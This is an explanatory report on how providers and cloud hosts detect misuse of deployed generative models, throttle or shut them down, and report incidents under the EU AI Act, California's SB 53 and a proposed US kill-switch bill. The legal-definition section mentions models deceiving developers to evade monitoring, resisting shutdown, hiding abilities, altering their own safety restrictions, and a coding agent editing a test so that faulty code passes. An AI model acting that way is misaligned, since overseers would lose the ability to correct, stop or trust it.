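# Incident reporting, capability throttling and shutdown requirements for deployed generative models

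## Who runs a deployed model and who can restrict it

A generative model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of data, that produces text, images, code or actions in response to a request. It counts as deployed once people outside the company that developed it can use it. That company, the provider, then needs ways to detect harm caused by the model, limit or stop the model, and inform those who must know. Other companies often act as intermediaries between the provider and the user, and the company that has to act sometimes lacks the means to do so.

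An incident is an event in which a model's behaviour, misuse or compromise caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Incident reporting means telling an authority, the customers or the public about an incident or near miss. Capability throttling limits how fast a model works, whom it serves or what it does while it stays in service, for example by capping requests per minute or blocking one kind of task for new accounts. A usage policy is the provider's list of forbidden uses, which customers accept by contract. An audit right is a right under a contract or statute to inspect another party's records, systems or conduct.

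A kill switch is a prepared means of stopping a model's operation quickly and completely. Refineries and chemical plants have long had similar systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, use the term more loosely to include narrow steps such as blocking a single network address or disconnecting one chip. They also point out that whoever has technical control over a switch may not be the model's developer, and this causes much of the practical difficulty.

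Most of these measures began as voluntary practice. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now both require providers to report certain incidents. Two findings in the same report help explain the shift. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers can miss a dangerous ability before release, and there is more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. If testing before release cannot settle whether a model is safe, control afterwards matters more. In September 2026, two months after an incident at OpenAI, California's governor issued an executive order to advance the creation of a kill switch, and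 members of the US Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act.

### One request from end to end

Suppose a clerk at an insurance firm asks a claims assistant to summarise a file. A small software company makes the assistant but did not train the model it uses. The assistant calls the model through a programming interface, or API, so the software company is an API customer. The software company buys this access from a cloud host, a company that serves other companies' models from its own data centres.

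When a clerk at the insurance firm asks a question about a claim, it goes first to the software company's server. The program there adds standing instructions, the text of the claim and the company's access key, then sends the request on. The software company therefore sees everything, and it is normally the only party beyond the insurance firm that can tell one clerk from another. It has the contract with the firm and can block one clerk without affecting anyone else.

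When a provider has no contract with the people who use a customer's product, it has to work through the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which are typical, a customer may build products for its own users, but those users must also follow Anthropic's usage policy. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its use of the service.

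Next the bundle reaches the host, whose gateway checks the key, counts the request against the account's quota and records the charge. On Amazon Bedrock, the model-serving business of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the host also runs the model. AWS keeps one deployment account for each provider in every region where Bedrock operates, and copies the provider's software into it. The provider cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs or prompts.

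Inside the data centre, a classifier, a smaller program that scores text for signs of forbidden use, may check the prompt before the model receives it and the answer before it leaves. Running the trained model to produce that answer is called inference. Whoever operates these systems handles the clerk's text at least until the answer is complete, and what they keep afterwards depends on the model and the contract. If the model consults an outside tool, such as a claims database, the tool's owner also receives part of the request. OpenAI warns its customers that such third parties apply their own retention policies.

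The model's response returns through the same operators that carried the request, and each of them can withhold it. Each may also log it under a different identifier. When a customer reaches Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, the response carries two request identifiers. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* advises customers to quote both when they ask for support, so that staff can find the request in both companies' systems. Without both identifiers, an investigator would have two sets of logs and no sure way to match them.

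Access can also fail further up the supply chain. Anthropic's commercial terms allow it to suspend a customer if one of Anthropic's vendors cuts off a service that the customer's access depends on. The clerk's assistant could therefore stop working because of a dispute between two companies the insurance firm has never dealt with.

### Four ways of deploying a model

The clerk's request took one route of several. The table sets out who holds what in each, in the ordinary case.

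| Way of deploying | Who sees the content | Who holds the logs | Who has the contract | Who can cut the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Provider | Provider | Provider, directly with the user | Provider |
| Provider's API | API customer and provider | Both, unless the provider has agreed to keep nothing | API customer with the user; provider with the API customer | API customer for one user; provider for the whole account |
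| Cloud host | API customer and host; on some platforms the provider | API customer and host; on some platforms the provider | API customer with the user; host, provider or both with the API customer | API customer, host, and the provider directly or through the host |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, if anyone | Provider grants a licence, and has often no other tie | Whoever runs the copy or supplies its computers |

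A provider that runs its own app holds nearly all the records and controls. Anthropic, for example, retains what people type into its consumer apps, and users accept its terms directly. In business versions, the customer gets some of this control. Under OpenAI's service terms, a customer's administrators may be able to suspend a colleague's access and, in ChatGPT Enterprise, read content and usage logs.

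Some customers who use a model through its provider's API can negotiate whether the provider keeps logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can obtain zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not store prompts and outputs after answering, and they then take on responsibility for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it can withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers where it needs to investigate severe risks.

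Providers want the logs to detect misuse as well as to keep records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse runs across many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. But banks, hospitals and other customers found it hard to let a supplier store their text. Under the compromise offered in 2026, the customer holds the logs and the provider's software searches them. Anthropic's version sends the resulting flags to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. In the rival design described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert, and the customer keeps the content.

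This improves privacy, but the provider may know that something serious has happened without knowing what, and has to rely on the customer to investigate. If the customer's own people are responsible for the misuse, the customer is investigating itself. The provider keeps some leverage. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the company's most capable models and the rules attached to them, real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to traffic under zero data retention, and Anthropic may withdraw a customer's zero data retention.

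The cloud company that sells a model does not always operate it. AWS sells Claude in two forms. On Bedrock, AWS operates the system, sets the rate limits and processes the data. On Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic does all of that, and AWS handles sign-in and billing. Microsoft's catalogue also includes both arrangements. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models it sells, does not share prompts with OpenAI, and has its own authorised employees review flagged content where human review is necessary. For Claude in the same catalogue, Anthropic operates the service and reviews what its safety systems flag, even when the service runs on Microsoft's machines.

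Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for the outside models it classes as "Advanced AI" and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Both Google and the model's provider run automated checks on them. Google can suspend customers, but Anthropic's terms govern the use of Claude on Google Cloud, and customers who want Claude Fable 5 must agree to share their data with Anthropic.

A provider can also require the host to police the model on its behalf. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review flagged items. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the flagged traffic. The difference comes from the providers, some of which make human review a condition of access to their models (AWS, *Data retention*). In June 2026, some Bedrock customers had switched on a setting that let AWS share data with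 the provider. AWS now labels that setting as legacy and shares nothing. Also in June 2026, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to two models for all users, InfoQ (2026) reported. Anthropic needed AWS to do this because it could not enter the accounts where those copies ran.

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and suitable computers can run the model without going through its provider. A provider that publishes the weights does not see the prompts or issue access keys, and it cannot recall copies already downloaded. It may still sue over a breach of the licence, but this is a slow and imperfect remedy.

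Many businesses would rather rent such a model from a host than run it themselves. Microsoft processes the prompts and outputs of models it hosts behind its serverless interface, while each model's licence governs its use. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for the partner and open models it serves, except those in the "Advanced AI" class. A host that leaves logging off can shut down its own copy of a model but may have little record of what that copy was doing.

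### How the measures depend on one another

Incident reports depend on logs, which providers may delete before anyone complains. Suppose an account misuses a model on 1 March and a victim complains on 10 April. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days will have deleted these on 31 March. It can report that the account was active, and perhaps that a classifier gave it a high score, but not what the user asked for. Anthropic exempts data under safety investigation from deletion, so if its staff had opened an investigation on 20 March, the prompts would still exist. Sometimes a provider can preserve evidence only by opening an investigation early, when it still has little to go on.

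Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company warn a customer, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access, if it suspects a violation. But a provider or host that sees only the software company's key cannot slow down one abusive clerk. It can slow the claims assistant for every insurer that uses it, or ask the software company to find the clerk.

Shutting down a model requires a list of every running copy and who operates it. For Claude Fable 5.2, that list covers Anthropic's own apps and API, Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, with a separate entry for each Bedrock region. Feldgoise and colleagues would also include how to reach each operator and how to verify that the shutdown worked. An incomplete list can make a shutdown ineffective. To guard against outages, Anthropic tells customers that they can run work on more than one platform and fail over between them,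 moving traffic to a second platform when the first stops responding. An operator who closes one route to contain an incident may therefore send the harmful requests to another.

An auditor needs the logs to check whether the provider acted on what it saw, and the list to know whether those logs cover every copy. An audit can easily miss a service, as the two forms of Claude on AWS show. AWS's standard audit reports and certifications include Bedrock but exclude Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS treats as a third party's product that customers must vet for themselves. A buyer who relied on AWS's audit report for "Claude on AWS" would have assurance only about Bedrock, though both services offer many of the same models.

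## Enforcing usage rules on API customers

### How a rule reaches the end user

A provider's rules reach the insurance clerk through a chain of contracts. The provider's commercial terms bind the software company, which needs matching terms with the insurance firm, and the firm needs a rule for its staff. The clerk will probably never read the provider's terms. If the software company leaves a prohibition out of its terms with the firm, the provider can still act against the software company, but the software company may have no contractual ground for cutting off the clerk's access.

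Anthropic applies its policy to everyone in this chain, including the end users of other companies' products and people who reach Claude through cloud hosts or authorised resellers. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later. Both companies forbid weapons development, attacks on computer systems, fraud, the sexual exploitation of children and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

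The two policies differ on other points. Anthropic bars customers from using Claude to make or suggest criminal justice decisions, such as whom to investigate or arrest, while OpenAI permits law-enforcement work that it has reviewed and approved. Anthropic also bans erotic chats, while OpenAI has no general ban on them. A software company that lets its clients choose between models therefore has to either base its terms on the stricter rule for each point or write separate terms for each model.

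The rules for a particular customer can differ from the published usage policy. Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with some government customers. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, each limited to one partner and one use, with conditions attached. Anyone judging whether a customer broke the rules would need to see that customer's contract as well as the policy.

Cloud hosts add their own rules. For example, Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, whichever service the customer has bought.

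Usage rules can become outdated when a software company passes them from the model provider to its own customers. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, keeps a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) among its technical documents. A customer who relied on that copy would miss the restrictions that OpenAI added a year later, so linking to the provider's live page is safer than keeping a copy. Anthropic emails its customers when it changes its policy or commercial terms, but the email goes to the software company, which has to pass the change on.

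### What the customer must do itself

Some duties fall to the customer alone because only the customer controls the finished product. Anthropic's requirements for insurance, for example, vary with the exact task. If a clerk asks an AI assistant to summarize a file, no special requirement applies. If the assistant recommends refusing a claim, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before the insurer acts, and the insurer must tell the claimant that AI helped produce it. An offer of part payment also needs this review, but if the assistant recommends paying in full, the insurer may act without it where the law allows.

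Anthropic has similar requirements for legal, medical, financial, housing and employment decisions, among others. OpenAI's shorter rule forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in insurance and other sensitive areas without human review.

Neither provider can easily tell whether the review happens. Each sees the assistant's recommendation in the API traffic but not what the insurer did next, and a clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day generates the same traffic as one who reads every file. The providers therefore depend on complaints, the customer's word or a right to audit. A careful customer will record who reviewed each recommendation, for how long, and how often the reviewer changed it, because reviewers who changed none of ten thousand recommendations probably did not read them.

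Anthropic's policy also requires chatbots that talk to consumers to disclose that they are AI, either by the start of the chat or in the product's interface. It holds customers responsible for what their agents do through tools and browsers. If a model controls machinery that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and the machinery must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. This last requirement also matters for enforcement, because a provider that suspends an account cannot know whether one of its models is operating machinery at the time.

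### Knowing who is behind a request

OpenAI used to vet each customer's application, and the changelog for its usage policies lists case-by-case requirements in 2021 and a formal app review in 2022. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval. The following month it dropped registration and relied on automated and manual monitoring. Vetting every application becomes impractical as their number grows, but monitoring lets a harmful application run until someone notices it. In November 2026 OpenAI restored prior approval only for services that give third parties direct access to its models. An ordinary product with a model inside it, such as the claims assistant, does not need approval.

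Providers may know very little about other business accounts at first. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement required the email address of the first authorised purchaser on the order form, and tied the service to specific legal entities through organisation identifiers. OpenAI also introduced a stronger check for its API in 2025, which requires someone to show a government-issued identity document on an organisation's behalf before it can use certain advanced models. Anthropic was rolling out identity checks for a few uses by April 2026, prompting users when they tried to reach certain capabilities, according to the copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. Some providers go further and reserve entire capabilities for verified users.

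An identity check gives the provider someone to hold responsible and makes it harder for a banned customer to return. It reveals little about what a customer intends to do, and customers can get past it with a borrowed or stolen identity document.

After sign-up, the customer identifies itself with an API key, a secret string sent with every request. Anthropic forbids its users to share keys or logins. If a thief copies the customer's key and misuses it, the misuse looks to the provider like the customer's own. A separate key for each product limits the damage, since the customer or the provider can revoke one key without disabling the others.

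An API key still does not distinguish one clerk from another. The software company can fix this by sending a code for each user with its requests, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces have a field for one. To make the code, the company might add a secret value to the clerk's email address and run the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that is impractical to reverse. Because the same clerk always gets the same string, the provider can notice that one user out of thousands keeps asking for malware without learning who that person is. It can then send the string to the software company, which can look the clerk up. Without the secret value, the provider could hash a list of likely email addresses and check for matches.

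The arrangement relies on the customer being honest, because a customer that wanted to hide misuse could give every user the same code or give one user a new code every hour.

### Classifiers and the base rate

No provider can have people read all its traffic, so automated systems choose which requests people see. The main difficulty is that forbidden requests are rare, so false flags can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden. If its classifier catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, it will flag 95 forbidden requests and about 100,000 innocent ones.

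Suppose every flagged request goes to a slower, more careful model, which keeps the flag on 95% of the forbidden requests and only 1% of the innocent ones. The table also shows how many reviewers the provider would need if each worked an eight-hour day and spent ten minutes on each remaining flag.

| System | Forbidden requests flagged per day | Innocent requests flagged per day | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
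|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | About 100,000 | About 0.1% | About 2,100 |
| Classifier and careful model | About 90 | About 1,000 | About 8% | About 23 |

Let *p* be the share of requests that are forbidden, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of innocent requests that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here *p* is one in a million, so lowering *f* can improve this share far more than raising *r*. Catching every forbidden request would add only five correct flags a day, while cutting *f* to a tenth of its current value would remove 90,000 false ones.

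These figures are invented, and they overstate how well the careful model works by assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Both may wrongly flag a crime novelist's poisoning scene, for example. If the careful model kept half of the innocent flags instead of 1%, reviewers would have to check 50,000 of them a day. It helps to give the careful model information the classifier lacked, such as the rest of the conversation.

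Hash matching, a much more precise method, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so it rarely flags an innocent file. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse material (Anthropic, 2026). Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018. Hash matching works only on files that investigators have already seen, however, and no equivalent list exists for new requests to plan a cyberattack.

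Counting flags by account also raises the share of reviewed cases that are real violations. Suppose the 100 million requests come from two million accounts, each sending 50, and ten of those accounts send ten forbidden requests apiece. After both automated checks, an innocent request has a one-in-100,000 chance of being flagged. If staff review only accounts with two or more flags in a day, they will see practically all ten offenders and about one innocent account every four days.

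Reviewing only accounts with repeated flags will still catch some legitimate customers, such as a novelist whose fiction resembles forbidden requests, because false flags tend to cluster on the same accounts. A patient attacker can also avoid review by opening a hundred accounts and sending one forbidden request from each.

Large API customers pose a different problem for the two-flag rule. A software company that sends ten million innocent requests a day through one key will collect about 100 false flags daily. The rule would keep the company under permanent suspicion, but if the provider raised the threshold to 200 flags, a single abusive clerk would go unnoticed. User codes let the provider apply the two-flag rule to each clerk, so a provider that cares about detection has a strong reason to require them.

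### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens to a flagged ChatGPT conversation. Trained staff read it in context, including the surrounding exchanges and the user's behaviour over time, and decide whether to dismiss it, pass it on for closer review or treat it as a violation. They have limited access to user data, through secure systems. If they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

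A blocked answer is weaker evidence of misuse than a violation confirmed by review. Anthropic tells users that triggering one of its real-time safeguards does not in itself mean they broke the policy. A provider that automatically suspended customers after a set number of blocks would punish hospitals and security firms for their ordinary work.

Immediate bans make sense for one person's chatbot account, but banning a software company from the API would also cut off every innocent clerk who uses its product. The provider therefore has reason to start with a warning that includes the code identifying the user, the times of the requests and a deadline for a reply. If the company finds and blocks the clerk responsible, the matter can end there. If it does nothing, the provider can restrict the account, then suspend it, then terminate the contract. The provider should skip the early steps when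 the company itself is the abuser or when waiting a day could get someone hurt.

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals twice a year. The early 2025 figures come from Anthropic (2025), and those for the second half of that year come from a later edition of the same report.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | About 3% |
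| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | About 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | About 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The totals don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts or its reviewers became more willing to admit them.

They also don't give an error rate. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans, but about 96% of banned accounts never appealed. If wrongful bans were as common among those accounts as among the ones that appealed, there would have been about 1.2 million of them. The true number is probably much lower, since an innocent user has more reason to appeal than someone who registered a thousand accounts automatically. A provider could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans and publishing the result.

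Anthropic does not publish separate figures for API customers and users of its own apps, so outsiders cannot tell how many businesses it has cut off. The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government data requests and child-safety reports, but not bans or appeals.

### Where enforcement is weak

Zero data retention removes the history that would reveal misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests. It also makes appeals harder, because if neither side kept the text, a customer who believes the classifier made a mistake has nothing to show the reviewer.

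The same gap appears when a cloud host holds the logs. The provider may not learn that one of the host's customers has broken the policy unless its contract requires the host to report what it finds. Anthropic describes its hash matching and detection of child abuse material as measures on its first-party services, so detection on other platforms depends at least partly on those platforms' own checks.

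Resellers add another company between the provider and the user. An unauthorised reseller may buy an ordinary account and sell access to hundreds of people, who all look like a single customer to the provider. Anthropic forbids this, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or disguise which product is making them. OpenAI requires intermediaries to get approval, but this rule will mainly cover companies willing to apply. Providers still have to detect the others from their traffic, for example by noticing an account that is busy at every hour in a dozen languages.

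People also come back after a ban. Anthropic's policy bars them from opening a new account or using an existing one, and bars others from lending them access. The company can enforce these rules once it recognises a banned user, but recognising them is hard when a new email address is free. For the same reason, 11.4 million banned accounts may represent far fewer people.

More logging and stronger identity checks would help with most of this, but they would reduce privacy. Claims files contain diagnoses, bank details and accusations of fraud. Stored text can leak, employees can misuse it, and governments can demand it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for user content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. False alarms add to the intrusion, since reviewers in the worked example would open about 1,000 innocent requests every day.

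The safety argument for retaining customers' data is strongest where the provider knows least about the customer. A hospital has named employees, its own security staff and unusually sensitive records. It can investigate a warning itself, so short retention by the provider sacrifices relatively little safety. The provider can't rely on an account opened yesterday with an email address and a payment card to investigate itself, and deleting that account's history promptly may destroy the only evidence. This favours retention rules that vary with the customer, provided that customers with zero retention keep and search their own logs.

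### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In 2025 Microsoft had to enforce its terms without looking at the customer's stored data. On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian had carried out the investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August.

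Smith, Microsoft's president, described the outcome to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the reviewers never opened the customer's content, because Microsoft's privacy commitments ruled that out in this kind of investigation. They instead examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which supported parts of the Guardian's account, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions, including ones for cloud storage and AI services.

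A host can thus learn a good deal from billing and support records even when it may not look at the customer's content. It knows how much storage a customer buys, where that storage is and which services run on it. But these records did not prompt the investigation. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access. Microsoft might not have noticed a customer whose employees never talked to journalists.

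The withdrawal also came late. Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after the first article, but the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of it, according to a Guardian report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to use AWS instead, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to its request for comment. Suspending the services earlier might have disrupted the transfer, but Microsoft would have been acting on an allegation it had not yet checked.

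The company limited its action to particular services and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Human Rights Watch (2025), with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, asked it to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. The disagreement is over how much service a provider should withdraw from a customer that breaks its rules, which usage policies usually leave to the provider's discretion.

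### Tumbler Ridge and referral to the police

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI could read the relevant conversations, and the dispute is about how it responded. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that Canadian police allege the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in February 2026 before taking her own life.

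In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the reviewers had not identified the credible and imminent planning that the company then required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which its system for spotting repeat violators had missed. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public.

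The threshold was high because overly broad referrals could cause distress and other unintended harm, according to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack*. In the base-rate example, a provider that sent the police every flag that survived both automated checks would send them about 1,000 innocent requests a day, along with 90 that broke the rules. Human review improves the ratio considerably, but even a request that breaks the rules is seldom a sign that its author will kill someone.

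OpenAI has since lowered the threshold for referral. Reviewers may now refer a user if they see a potential risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary stated that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it under the new rules. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks on the thresholds that its automated systems use.

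By April 2026 OpenAI had publicly described how it escalates cases. Staff refer cases with signs of serious real-world harm for a more detailed investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. The company notifies the police if the risk to others appears imminent and credible. OpenAI has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot test whether the earlier account would have met them.

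British Columbia disputes the company's version of the original decision. In a suit filed in a California federal court on 21 September 2026, the province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The court has not yet ruled on the allegation. Even if it is true, O'Leary's statement about the threshold could be accurate, because staff may have recommended a referral that the written rules did not require. The case would then depend on who had the authority to decide and what reasons they recorded.

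The province's attorney general also complained that OpenAI had refused to give the government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Under its data-request policy, OpenAI discloses user data to governments only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). The emergency exception will rarely apply once an attack is over, so a government that wants the records generally needs a court order or similar demand.

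Some of the conversations became public anyway. An American journalist reported in September that the chatbot had helped the attacker get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). Prime Minister Mark Carney then promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant a new law or the digital safety bill already before Parliament (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

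That bill, C-34, would have a new Digital Safety Commission write guidelines on when the operator of a large chatbot or social media service should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. In the text published by the Parliament of Canada, the guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the danger need not be imminent. However, section 17 does not itself make notification compulsory.

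Under section 12 of the bill, operators need not search proactively for harmful content. Yet section 51 would require a chatbot to break off the conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to kill, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. To recognise such statements, operators would in practice need to run a classifier on every conversation, even if they kept no logs.

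Opponents fear that operators would report too much. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in the Epoch Times, argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue give companies every incentive to report when in doubt. The bill does require the Commission to consider privacy and freedom of expression when it writes the guidelines, but a company deciding whether to report a frightening conversation will also consider the penalty.

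The bill was still in committee as of 5 December 2026, and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Its duties would apply to whoever operates a chatbot service, which could be an API customer with a popular product built on another company's model. Such a customer would know the user's name, while the model provider might have only a code for that user, so a useful report to the police would have to come from the customer or with its help.

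## Deciding that an incident has happened and how serious it is

A provider with a flagged conversation, like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case, must decide what to do about the user and whether the event counts as an incident. The second decision determines who gets involved. The alert sits in a queue until somebody declares an incident. Engineers then drop other work, staff stop the routine deletion of logs, and lawyers check whether a reporting deadline has started to run.

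American and European laws define incidents to establish what providers must report to regulators, and much of what these definitions cover involves harm that has already happened. A provider that waited until an event met a legal definition would often act too late.

### Four definitions

The EU AI Act uses the term *serious incident*. Under Article 3(49), this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

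- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition applies to two reporting duties. The duty in Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the one in Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models.

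The Act does not define "incident" or give a measure of "serious". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets both terms. Under the draft, an AI system has caused a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred in the same form without it, so a wrong scan analysis that misleads a doctor can count as a cause. A hospital stay is serious harm to health, and damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. The draft covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes reports under Article 55, so the provider of a general-purpose model can use these interpretations as a guide but cannot rely on them.

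The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*. Three require harm: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

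A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

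The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House of Representatives bill that is not yet law, defines a *covered incident* to include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Three other kinds of incident count even if they cause no harm: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down; a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples of loss of control include a model that alters its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

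The loss-of-control category, read literally, has no minimum severity. It would include a coding agent that edits a test so that its faulty program passes, because the agent is pursuing a goal nobody intended. A large provider might see many such cases every day. Regulators would have to narrow the category in practice or accept large numbers of trivial reports.

The Commission's draft quotes non-binding definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms resemble those in the EU list, but the threshold is lower because any injury counts, as does any breach of labour or intellectual property rights. The threshold for a *serious* AI incident is roughly the same as the EU's.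 An event that is only potentially harmful is an *AI hazard*, which can include near misses.

| Definition | Does it need actual harm? | Does it cover misuse? | Does it reach tests and unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Yes | Reasonably foreseeable misuse, on the draft guidance's reading | Disputed |
| Critical safety incident (SB 53) | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | Yes, including weapons help and stolen weights, if the harm is great enough | Yes, except deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it |
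| Covered incident (H.R. 9917) | Only in the category for deaths and damage | Unclear | Not tests; apparently unreleased models in other use |
| Incident and hazard (OECD) | Incident yes, hazard no | Yes | Yes, since both include development |

Misuse is the hardest case to classify. A provider can foresee that some users will ask for help with fraud or violence, so it is unclear where "reasonably foreseeable misuse" ends. Under H.R. 9917, a criminal who tricks a model into attacking a company has given it a goal the developer did not intend. Whether this counts as a loss of control may depend on whether the criminal is an "operator", which the bill does not define.

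Police allege eight deaths in the Tumbler Ridge killings, which would put them below both American thresholds. SB 53 would also exclude them because a chatbot conversation of that sort is not among the three kinds of conduct it lists. Under the EU definition a single death is enough, and the dispute would be whether the attack would have happened in the same form without the chatbot.

The AI Act does not mention near misses, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does. The Code is a set of voluntary commitments under the Act that OpenAI signed in 2025. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds three places where the Code mentions near misses. They can require a signatory to reassess its whole safety framework or update its report on a model, and they also inform how it identifies systemic risks. A signatory therefore has to track events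 it may never have to report.

### A severity scale

The scale below is an invented example that a provider could adapt. Staff grade an event by the worst harm it has caused or could still cause. They then raise the grade by one level, up to level 4, if the harm is still spreading or nobody can explain the cause.

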